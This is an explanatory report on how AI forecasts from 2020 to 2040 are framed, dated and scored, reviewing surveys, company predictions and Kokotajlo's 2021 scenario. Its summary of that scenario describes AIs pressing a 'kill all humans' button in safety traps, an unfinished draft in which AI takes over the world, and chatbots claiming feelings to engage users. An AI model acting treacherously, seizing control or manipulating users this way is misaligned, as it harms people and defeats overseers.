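# Scenario forecasts of AI development, 2020 to 2040: their periods, their milestones and their record

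## How AI forecasts are dated, divided into periods and scored

An AI forecast is a dated statement about what artificial intelligence will be able to do, how widely people will use it, or what will follow from that use. *Timeline of AI timelines*, a wiki page that collects such forecasts, starts with Alan Turing, who in 1950 expected that by 2000 people would be unable to tell a computer's answers from a human's. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. Since 2020 researchers, professional forecasters, companies and governments have published far more detailed forecasts, for dates from one year ahead to about 2040. Some of those dates have now passed.

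Judging whether a forecast came true is often hard, because readers mistake a plan for a prediction or the year a forecaster thought most likely for a deadline, or because nobody decided beforehand what would count as coming true.

### Scenarios, probabilities, targets and recommendations

A scenario is a connected account of one possible course of events, usually with dates. It need not carry a probability. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a story that opens with unreliable AI agents in mid-2025 and reaches superhuman AI in 2027. They wrote it one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They said they aimed for predictive accuracy, but also described the story as one of many possible futures. These statements are compatible, but each uncertain step added to a story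 makes it less likely to happen exactly as told. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the steps before it, has only about an 11% chance of doing so.

Other scenario writers make no claim to accuracy. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, called its own scenarios "not predictive". Its team took nine yes-or-no questions about the future of AI, which allow 512 combinations of answers, and discarded the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers. It discarded a world with powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and no large-scale misuse of them because it thought misuse more relevant to policy, although it did not consider that world unlikely.

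A probability forecast states how likely an event is by a given date or gives a range for a quantity, usually without a story. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* gathers such forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where users predict events. The June 26, 2026 version lists a 27% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) arrives before 2028, a 49% chance before 2030 and a 77% chance before 2040.

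A target is a date that an organisation sets for its own work. In autumn 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it wanted an "automated research intern" by September 2026. That month it declared the goal met, and it is now working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An organisation can move staff and money to meet its target, which an outside forecaster cannot do. OpenAI also judged for itself whether it had met the goal, using its own measurements, and Fortune (2026) repeated that qualification.

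*AI 2040* is a recommendation written in the form of a forecast. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, says its newer scenario describes what should happen. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Without their action, it would have arrived in 2030. Axios, which received the document first, presented it in July 2026 as a call to slow down (*First look*, 2026).

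Many forecasts are conditional. The dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) apply only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slowed development, a milestone that arrived late would not count against those dates.

### The most likely year and the median year

Suppose a forecaster, writing in late 2026, spreads her expectations for one milestone like this:

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
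|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 75% |
| 2036–2045 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2045, or never | 10% | – |

Her modal year, the most likely one, is 2028. Her median date, by which she gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived, is the middle of 2030. By her numbers, there is a 70% chance that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of 2028. Her 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2045. The median is later than the mode because the milestone can arrive only a little earlier than she expects but could arrive decades later.

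Real forecasts have this shape too. *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), discusses the distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, held for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own distribution, for AI that transforms the world on a comparable scale, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to 100 years away.

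Comparing a modal year with a median can misstate how far a forecast has moved. When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, its authors' modal year was 2027, while Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, to the end of 2030. Measuring from 2027 adds a year to that shift. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the Washington Post compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. The Guardian and the Independent compared the old mode with the date that the group's computer model produces when every input takes its median value.

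One reader of Ord's essay found it somewhat disingenuous to build a scenario around the modal year. A co-author of *AI 2027* replied in the comments that this is fine as long as the year falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers are open about it. He added that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when drafting began, and that moving the nearly finished text to 2028 would have taken a lot of work. Ord worries that most people treat a named year as the point after which they can complain that nothing has happened, and he expects some of them to dismiss the whole idea once 2027 has passed.

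### Three ways to divide the future

The simplest way to divide forecasts is by calendar date, and anyone can tell when a date has come. *AI 2027* has chapters for "Mid 2025" and "Late 2025", and many forecasts aim at 2030 or 2040. Forecasts can also be divided by political term. Ord did this with Kokotajlo's distribution and found a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. This division is useful to people whose plans depend on who is president. But calendar boundaries are unrelated to how the technology develops, so a milestone that slips from December to January can fall in a different period even though nothing important has changed.

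Forecasters may instead count from the day of writing, as Simon did with "within twenty years", which gave him a deadline of 1985. Forecasts generally get worse the further ahead they reach, so counting this way allows a fair comparison between a 2020 forecast for 2025 and a 2025 forecast for 2030. But if the starting date is left out, the deadline isn't fixed, and a forecaster can repeat "in ten years" every year without ever being checked against a result.

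The remaining option is to divide by capability, with a new period starting when AI can do a particular thing. The usual dividing line is the automation of AI research. If AI systems take over most of the work of making better AI systems, progress may speed up sharply, and earlier trends may be a poor guide to what follows. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* sorts its five core scenarios partly by whether automated research drives rapid growth towards general-purpose agents or progress levels off and narrower applications take over.

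Phases of this kind suit the subject better than calendar years, but they are hard to observe. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see that the path enters the cloud, but once they are in thin mist, they cannot agree on whether they have entered it. He cites a February 2026 article in *Nature* that argued that the AI of the day already counted as AGI. Ord sets the bar a bit higher but grants that this is debatable.

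### The dispute over near-, medium- and long-term AI

Academics were arguing about the labels "near-term" and "long-term" before most of the forecasts appeared, and their disagreement was only partly about time. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) described two camps. "Presentists" wanted to focus on existing AI and its immediate successors, and on problems such as biased algorithms. "Futurists" wanted to focus on much more powerful systems that might one day transform or endanger humanity. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made the best-known presentist remark when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

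Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combined at least four different things: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its impacts lie, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. Writers switched between these, sometimes within a single definition. One career guide cited in the paper defines near-term issues by timing, as those society is grappling with today, but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly when AI is much more advanced.

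Prunkl and Whittlestone give an example of the harm this does. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon, and offered this as an answer to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned of its dangers. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in reply that Bostrom's case did not depend on superhuman AI being close. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the two sides really disagreed about whether work on the problem today was important and likely to achieve anything, which an argument about dates could not have settled.

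Separating capabilities from impacts also makes neglected questions easier to see. For example, present-day algorithms could entrench inequalities for generations, a long-term impact of near-term AI. Many questions also fall between the near term and the long term, such as Prunkl and Whittlestone's example of what different sectors might look like in five to ten years if current trends continue.

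*Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Seth Baum, 2020) lists six dimensions that people use to separate near-term, medium-term and long-term AI: the calendar, feasibility, certainty, capability, impact and urgency. It defines near-term AI by feasibility, as AI that already exists or that developers are actively working on with a clear path to building and deploying it. It defines long-term AI by capability, as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. Medium-term AI is everything in between. *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (Parson, Re and colleagues, 2019) had instead used human control to set the upper boundary of the middle period. In that period, AI reshapes societies while people still mostly direct it.

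Baum hoped that the medium term could be common ground, early enough to interest presentists and late enough to interest futurists, but conceded that it might be a "dead zone" that interests neither. He also acknowledged that his definitions don't tie the periods to fixed dates. A B-52 bomber that flies into the 2050s with today's algorithms would be running near-term AI thirty years from now. If the most optimistic researchers are right about AGI, long-term AI could arrive quite soon.

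Papers differed in how they used these terms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopted Baum's definitions, on the grounds that the terms are useful if defined precisely. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) used "long-term" for effects that are large and lasting, regardless of when the AI that causes them arrives.

Baum's scheme is reasonable for research agendas but works badly for scoring forecasts, because most forecasters are trying to predict how long his medium term will last. If the *Nature* argument is right, what was the long term in 2020 had begun by early 2026; otherwise, the medium term may have decades to run.

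Periods in this report are counted from the day a forecast was published. Near term means up to three years, medium term three to ten, and long term more than ten. In *AI 2027*, the year 2027 is near term. In *AI 2040*, the year 2040 is long term, and the 2030 arrival that governments prevent is medium term. Sources that divide time differently are identified in the text.

### Milestones that someone can check

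A capability milestone is something that an AI system can do in a test or a demonstration. A deployment milestone is a stated level of real use, revenue, employment effect or physical installation. One of the Centre for Future Generations' nine questions is about a capability milestone, whether AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold, even if nobody is using them for it. The Centre also considered a deployment milestone, whether more than a billion people use AI every week, but left it out of the nine.

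Forecasters can be right about when an AI system will first demonstrate a capability and wrong about when that capability will be widely used, so it is best to score the two separately. Wide use also depends on price, reliability, regulation, habit and the supply of chips, and a person who understands the research may know little about any of these.

Either type of milestone can be checked only if it has a named measure, a threshold, a date and a judge. "AI will be excellent at programming by 2027" has only the date. "A model will solve at least 90% of the tasks in a named test by December 31, 2027, according to the organisation that runs the test" has all four. A deployment milestone could use a company's revenue for a given year, as reported in its audited accounts. OpenAI defines its "research intern" milestone as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction,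 including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition gives a rough task length but no success rate, and it leaves OpenAI to judge whether the milestone has been met.

A forecast with a precise threshold can still be hard to score. The Centre for Future Generations also considered a rise in US unemployment of at least five percentage points "compared to the baseline due to AI". Scoring that would require an estimate of what unemployment would have been without AI, which economists could dispute for years.

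A more precise milestone can also be less relevant. Ord's preferred milestone is the point at which AI could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, or has doubled the pace of technological progress, or something on that scale. A commenter objected that people would dispute for years whether it had been reached. Ord agreed that it was vague, but thought the more precise alternatives were worse for his purpose. He argued that if the test is whether AI can replace 99% of fully remote jobs, the answer may depend on the last few jobs that people reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons, which hardly matters to someone who wants to know how long there is to prepare. Ord has a point about planning, but the commenter is right that such disputes would make the milestone a poor one for scoring forecasts.

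Capability forecasts often use three measures. One is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare different models on the same test. Benchmarks are cheap to run, but once the best models get nearly everything right, the score can't measure further progress. Models may also have seen the answers in training.

A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a stated reliability, usually 50% or 80%. Length is measured by the working time a skilled human needs, not the time the model takes. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives models many tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to their success rates, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A 50% horizon of two hours means the model fails about half of two-hour tasks. The same model's 80% horizon is shorter.

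The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Because the index puts easy and hard benchmarks on one scale, it allows comparisons between old and new models even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. Its points have no everyday meaning, so it is more useful for measuring the speed of progress than for describing what a given model can do.

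### Keeping score

The simplest method is to count hits, partial hits and misses. Suppose that of a scenario's 20 checkable claims, ten came true, four came partly true and six failed. The score is 12 out of 20 if partial hits earn half a point, and ten if they earn nothing. The score also depends on which claims the scorer chooses, since a safe prediction counts for as much as a surprising one. The choice of forecasts is biased too, because people look up the ones that did well, such as Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*. Counting also gives little credit for events that happen later than forecast, which is why the AI Futures Project prefers to estimate the speed of progress. It estimates that actual progress has been about 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

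Probability forecasts allow something stricter. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950 for weather forecasts. Take the probability *p* that the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, square the result, and average over all questions. A perfect forecaster gets 0 and a perfectly wrong one gets 1. Someone who answers 50% every time gets 0.25. Here is an invented case with four questions, in which a forecaster competes with a rival who just extends the recent trend:

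| Question | Forecaster | Trend | Happened? | Forecaster's squared error | Trend's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| B | 70% | 80% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| C | 60% | 40% | No | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| D | 20% | 10% | No | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Brier score | | | | 0.125 | 0.053 |

Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so question C accounts for most of the forecaster's score. It also gives her a reason to state the probability she believes. If she believes that an event has probability *q* and states *p*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating or hedging would worsen her expected score.

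Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and if their 90% intervals contain the true value nine times in ten. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) tested his readers' calibration before the outcomes were known. He had asked them for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On how the best AI system would rank in a programming contest, the intervals were so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain the true value, even though readers were free to answer "between 0 and 100%". Carlini saw the same overconfidence on all the questions, among both enthusiasts and sceptics.

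Good calibration alone is not very useful. A person who gives 50% to every question, on a list where half the events happen, is perfectly calibrated but hasn't shown which events are more likely. Measuring calibration also takes many questions, and the arrival of AGI can happen at most once. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2028, that will not refute a forecaster who gave it a 27% chance of arriving by then.

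Forecasts should also be compared with a simple extension of the recent trend. The invented forecaster scored 0.125, half the score of someone who always answers 50%, and would look skilled without the comparison to the trend, which did better. Most measures of AI have gone up year after year, so a forecaster who predicts higher scores, bigger computers and more users will often be right without any particular insight. Forecasters should get credit for what they got right and the trend would have got wrong. The trend itself depends on the years chosen, because a line through the last two years can give a quite different forecast from a line through the last six. A scorer who picks the line after seeing the results can make almost any forecaster look good or bad.

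## Forecasts one year ahead

Forecasts for the coming year are the easiest to check and account for most of the published scores. In the winter of 2024–25, AI Digest ran an online survey about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The survey had five questions on benchmarks, four on risk ratings, one on revenue and one on public concern. Epoch AI later compared the answers with the outcomes in an analysis written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

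### A survey about 2025

The 421 respondents came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The results therefore show how well people who expect fast progress could forecast AI one year ahead.

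| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (an expert's solution scores 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
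| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity risk rating rises | Low | 60% chance | Yes, to medium |
| OpenAI's rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rises | Medium | 30% chance | Yes, to high |
| OpenAI's model autonomy rating rises | Low | 65% chance | Yes, to medium |
| OpenAI's persuasion rating rises | Medium | 40% chance | None: OpenAI dropped the category |
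| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two of the starting scores changed because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. The nearly perfect figure of 40% therefore combines two errors in opposite directions.

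The benchmark forecasts were least accurate for Cybench. Based on the reasons a few dozen respondents gave, Epoch AI suspects that many did not extend the existing trend. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, partly because respondents expected companies to train their models specifically for that test. The OSWorld result is harder to interpret because the benchmark's maintainers replaced or changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

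Three of the forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings can be scored. Two were on the right side of 50%, but the three together have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Most of that score comes from the 30% forecast on chemical and biological weapons. Respondents doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic training, but by Epoch's reading GPT-5.2 could. Three questions are too few to show a lack of skill. The questions asked people to predict OpenAI's decisions as well as its technology, and OpenAI was free to abolish a category, as it did with persuasion.

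Respondents made their largest error on revenue, which they underestimated. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed revenue would keep growing two- to threefold a year. Tripling from the correct starting figure would still have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Respondents overestimated public concern, and some expected job losses and worries about safety to make AI a leading political issue within the year.

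About a third of respondents also gave 80% intervals. These contained the true value 86–87% of the time for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, so they were slightly too wide, but only 70% of the time for Cybench and 58% for revenue. The respondents were overconfident mainly where growth surprised them, unlike Carlini's readers, who were overconfident about everything.

In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which announced a follow-up survey, AI Futures Project noted that the median respondent had been about right on benchmarks and expected human-level machine intelligence in 2030. From this it drew what it called the naive inference that the world was roughly on track for 2030. Epoch's comparison gives that inference little support, because respondents who expected such machines by 2030 did no better on the benchmarks than those who expected them later. The second group did slightly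 better, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree by decades about what those scores mean for the automation of work.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who does research on AI forecasting, came third in the survey. In her review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had expected too much progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before the o3 announcement. She forecast revenue of $17 billion. The question asked for December's revenue multiplied by twelve, and she first attributed her error to having read it as the whole year's total, which did come to about $17 billion. She then realised that she had multiplied the starting figure by the growth she expected, so the misreading did not explain the error.

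In January 2026 she published forecasts for the end of that year. Several roughly extended a trend. For example, the ECI stood at 154 and was rising by 15.5 points a year, and she forecast 169. She expected the longest 50% time horizon measured by METR to reach 24 hours, but by early March she thought this was clearly too low. She also named five pairs of tasks, and gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task in each pair by December 31 and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. On August 13 she scored them in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

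| Area | Task at about 80% | Status in August | Task at about 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player of Slay the Spire 2 who has practised for 50 hours | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
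| Making games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure or a very good visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

The Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In 2025 AI models reached the gold-medal standard, but all of them failed the sixth problem, usually the hardest. Cotra thought they would probably solve the sixth problem in 2026, and that July several systems got full marks on the whole paper. Planning a wedding takes less brilliance, but an AI would have to find a venue within the budget, negotiate with caterers and photographers, track replies, keep a seating plan and schedule the toasts, all without a human taking over. Cotra thinks lapses in reliability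 and judgement would cause serious problems in a project of that size. She is confident that no AI has done this, because there is an obvious market for it and she would have heard.

She concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but the number of completed tasks isn't enough to show this. Her probabilities imply about five of the ten tasks done by the end of December, or about three by mid-August at an even pace. By then AI had clearly done two and probably a third. It had done a fourth, the mathematics paper, "in spirit", having settled more than a dozen open questions, though readers doubted that it could write up the results unaided. Her conclusion depends on how early and how decisively AI completed the mathematics tasks, and she called logistics and video roughly on track. She also noted that she had picked tasks that are easy to specify, which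 tend to be easier for AI.

The same January post gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and see its progress slow by less than a quarter. If that doesn't happen, it will be only very weak evidence that her forecast was accurate.

### Sixty-nine predictions graded by their authors

Like Cotra, the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions. Each edition ends with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. Of the 69 graded predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the report counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. That is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits earn half a point. The predictions made in 2025 did worst on full hits, with two out of ten.

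The authors require each prediction to name an event, a threshold and a deadline. They give a partial grade when a prediction was right in direction but failed a specific condition, for example because a different company was responsible or a number came close to the threshold without crossing it. The authors say they never edit the wording after publication, and they print a one-line reason beside each verdict. They advise readers to be suspicious of the partial grades.

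Some full hits deserve suspicion too. The reasons printed in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) make it possible to check them:

- In 2021 the authors predicted that a small model would match the best accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, with a tenth of the parameters. The model they credited had about a fifth of the parameters and fell more than a percentage point short.
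- In 2023 they predicted that an AI-generated song would enter the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's top hits of 2024. Their evidence was an older song that they said had "already" done this and another that reached number 27 in Germany.
- Also in 2023, they predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of AI chips. A note beside the verdict records that the 2024 edition broadened this to "acquires or builds", which is hard to square with the rule against editing.

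If those three became misses, the record would fall to 43% on full hits and 53% with half credit. Self-assigned grades can therefore still be useful if the evidence is public, but they are probably a few points too high, perhaps more by a stricter examiner's standards. They are not always lenient. The 2018 prediction that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war was graded a miss, although chips were at the centre of US export controls by 2022.

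Even if the predictions are graded honestly, their difficulty is unknown because they carry no probabilities. The forecasters say that most concern unlikely events, which would make a 57% hit rate impressive. But their hits include the predictions that challengers would not meaningfully weaken Nvidia's position and that global AI governance would hardly get beyond voluntary commitments. One of the nine open predictions for 2027 is listed only as "AGI 2027", with no threshold.

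In an analysis of the 59 predictions made up to 2024, those about products, adoption and company behaviour scored highest, at 75% with half credit, and those about research scored 63%. Predictions about investment and geopolitics scored lowest, at 38% each, but there were only four in each category. Many of the incorrect predictions were about a particular deal, such as a takeover of one of five chip start-ups, that did not close within the year.

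An outside grader has less reason to be generous but still chooses which predictions to examine. *2025 in AI predictions* examined a prediction that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, by the end of 2025. It marked the prediction false, citing a top score of 37.2%.

### How much of the code AI writes

Company executives know about unreleased models, but they also benefit when progress looks rapid. On March 10, 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. The transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025), shows that he expected programmers to keep deciding what to build and how. He did not say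 whose code he meant or how to count it. The period for the 90% forecast ended in September 2025. The twelve-month forecast can hardly be wrong, because it says only what "may" happen.

The AI-written share of Google's new code was far below the 90% that Amodei forecast for autumn 2025. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives the share as 25% in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, with human developers reviewing the code. Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, gives a figure of around 30% for April 2025. A straight line through the October 2024 and April 2025 figures would have reached about 35% by that autumn, an error of 15 points compared with 40 for Amodei's forecast.

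The kindest reading is that he meant Anthropic's own code. In October 2025 he said that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this to "many teams". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, disputed it. Based partly on private conversations with staff, it estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged code (code that engineers add to the shared codebase) on average, and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting single-use scripts would raise the share, perhaps to nearly 90%, but few listeners would have understood the claim that way.

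In January 2026 Boris Cherny, head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's official figure for May was lower. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code that month, up from low single digits before February 2025. Amodei therefore correctly predicted a very large change but misjudged its speed, even at his own company.

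The share of code written by AI is also a weak measure of its contribution, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Redwood Research guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive. By the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but that does not mean engineers were doing eight times as much useful work.

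In a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin may be fair for a forecast made a decade ahead, but it is too wide to test a forecast made six months ahead.

### Powerful AI and the research intern

Four days before Amodei's talk, Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its recommendations for US policy. The company expected "powerful AI" nearly two years later, in late 2026 or early 2027. Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every digital interface that a human worker can, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. They would work alone on tasks lasting "hours, days, or even weeks".

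The deadline for Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 has not passed. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (2025) gives the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. It counts the forecast as clearly false if by the start of July 2027 AI obviously cannot automate AI research, most remote scientific work or most remote office jobs. Since Anthropic had published no interim milestones, it also proposes some for a path to powerful AI by March 2027. On that path, by September 2026 AI would usually complete engineering tasks that take a competent human many months, and research engineers would work about five times as fast.

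His scepticism rested partly on METR's trend, which implied a 50% time horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026. That trend now looks too slow, since by March Cotra had found even 24 hours too low. But a horizon of about a day on benchmark tasks is far short of months of real engineering, and evidence from inside OpenAI suggests that AI had not closed that gap by September.

That evidence comes from OpenAI's report on its "research intern". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced the intern and researcher targets in a livestream in October 2025 and warned that "we may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). When OpenAI declared the intern goal met, it published usage data in *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August its research organisation was using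 3.1 agent-workdays (each is eight hours of running time by AI agents) for every day of human labour. This measures how much work people hand to agents, and does not mean that each researcher's agents could replace three colleagues, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026).

Success rates rose between January and July, according to an AI classifier that judged the results. Yet over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. This doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, since human interns need help too. But OpenAI's definition extends to tasks of a few days, much longer than those that already often needed help, and sets no limit on interventions, so outsiders can't tell whether the system met it comfortably or barely.

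The target for March 2028, an automated AI researcher, is more demanding. Fortune describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. In August 2026, high-level planning was a minimal part of what agents at OpenAI produced, and people still chose the research priorities.

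## What 2026 Looks Like, a five-year scenario written in 2021

In August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* on the forum LessWrong. He was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. The scenario has a chapter forecasting AI development for each year from 2022 to 2026. Its record is now one of the main arguments for taking his later scenario, *AI 2027*, seriously.

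### How Kokotajlo wrote it

The essay grew out of an online workshop in June 2021. In the invitation, *Vignettes workshop* (2021), Kokotajlo asked participants to write plausible future histories of AI, criticise the implausible parts of each other's histories, and revise. He wrote his own by writing a history of 2022, assuming it had happened, writing 2023 on that basis, and so on. He thought most authors instead pick an ending and arrange events to reach it. He also wanted dates and numbers, because most serious discussion of AI's future was very abstract. At several points he kept an event that seemed implausible because he could think of nothing better, and he fully expected reality to diverge quickly from the story.

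In the scenario, training the biggest models in 2023 costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes up much of the output of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, so in 2024 companies refine the models they have instead of training bigger ones. By 2025 they are making models work longer on each answer, and a system built this way masters a difficult board game. In 2026 the same technology produces useful assistants. Kokotajlo based the costs on projections by Ajeya Cotra, but assumed that computing would get cheaper and algorithms better about 50% faster than she expected, and that companies would spend a bit less.

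When he published the essay, he said he was stopping at 2026 to get feedback before writing the rest. In a comment after ChatGPT's release, he explained more fully that AI took over the world in his unfinished draft of 2027, and that he found this difficult and confusing to write about. His median date for advanced AI had been about 2029. He wanted this on record because he thought many readers who expected such AI to be decades away had found the story reasonable without noticing where it was heading. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), OpenAI hired him a year after the essay, which limited what he could say in public. He left in 2024, and *AI 2027* became the sequel.

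### The story, year by year

In the 2022 chapter, OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 is obsolete, the big companies have models trained on images as well as text, and hype is building. Chatbots are "fun to talk to but erratic and ultimately considered shallow by intellectuals". Programmers start to build what Kokotajlo calls bureaucracies, programs that divide a task among many calls to a model and pass results between them.

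A year later in the scenario, "the hype is insane", although most of the new apps don't work yet. The biggest models have about half a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and revenue is "high enough to recoup training costs within a year or so."

In the 2024 chapter, enthusiasm fades because most people who want a chatbot already have one. The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The chip shortage eases as new factories open, while China and the US are in "a full-on chip battle now, with export controls and tariffs". Some systems reason in a "stream of consciousness", writing notes to themselves, but the notes drift off topic and often turn into gibberish. Russia uses language models to produce cheap propaganda, and political campaigns train models to shift voters' opinions in the months before "Harris' election".

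In the scenario's 2025, AIs can play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them, "as well as human experts". Bigger models have gone out of fashion, and "what's cool is making them run longer, in bureaucracies of various designs". Safety researchers set traps to see whether AIs will act treacherously. Some AIs press a "kill all humans" button in one test, but others refuse in another, so the public isn't shocked.

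The last chapter opens with "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned." Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots and the stock market is booming, but the world economy is growing no faster than before. The internet has split into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, each with its own censorship and propaganda. Chatbots describe their pains and pleasures and complain that the system is rigged, because users find that more interesting than chatbots that deny having feelings.

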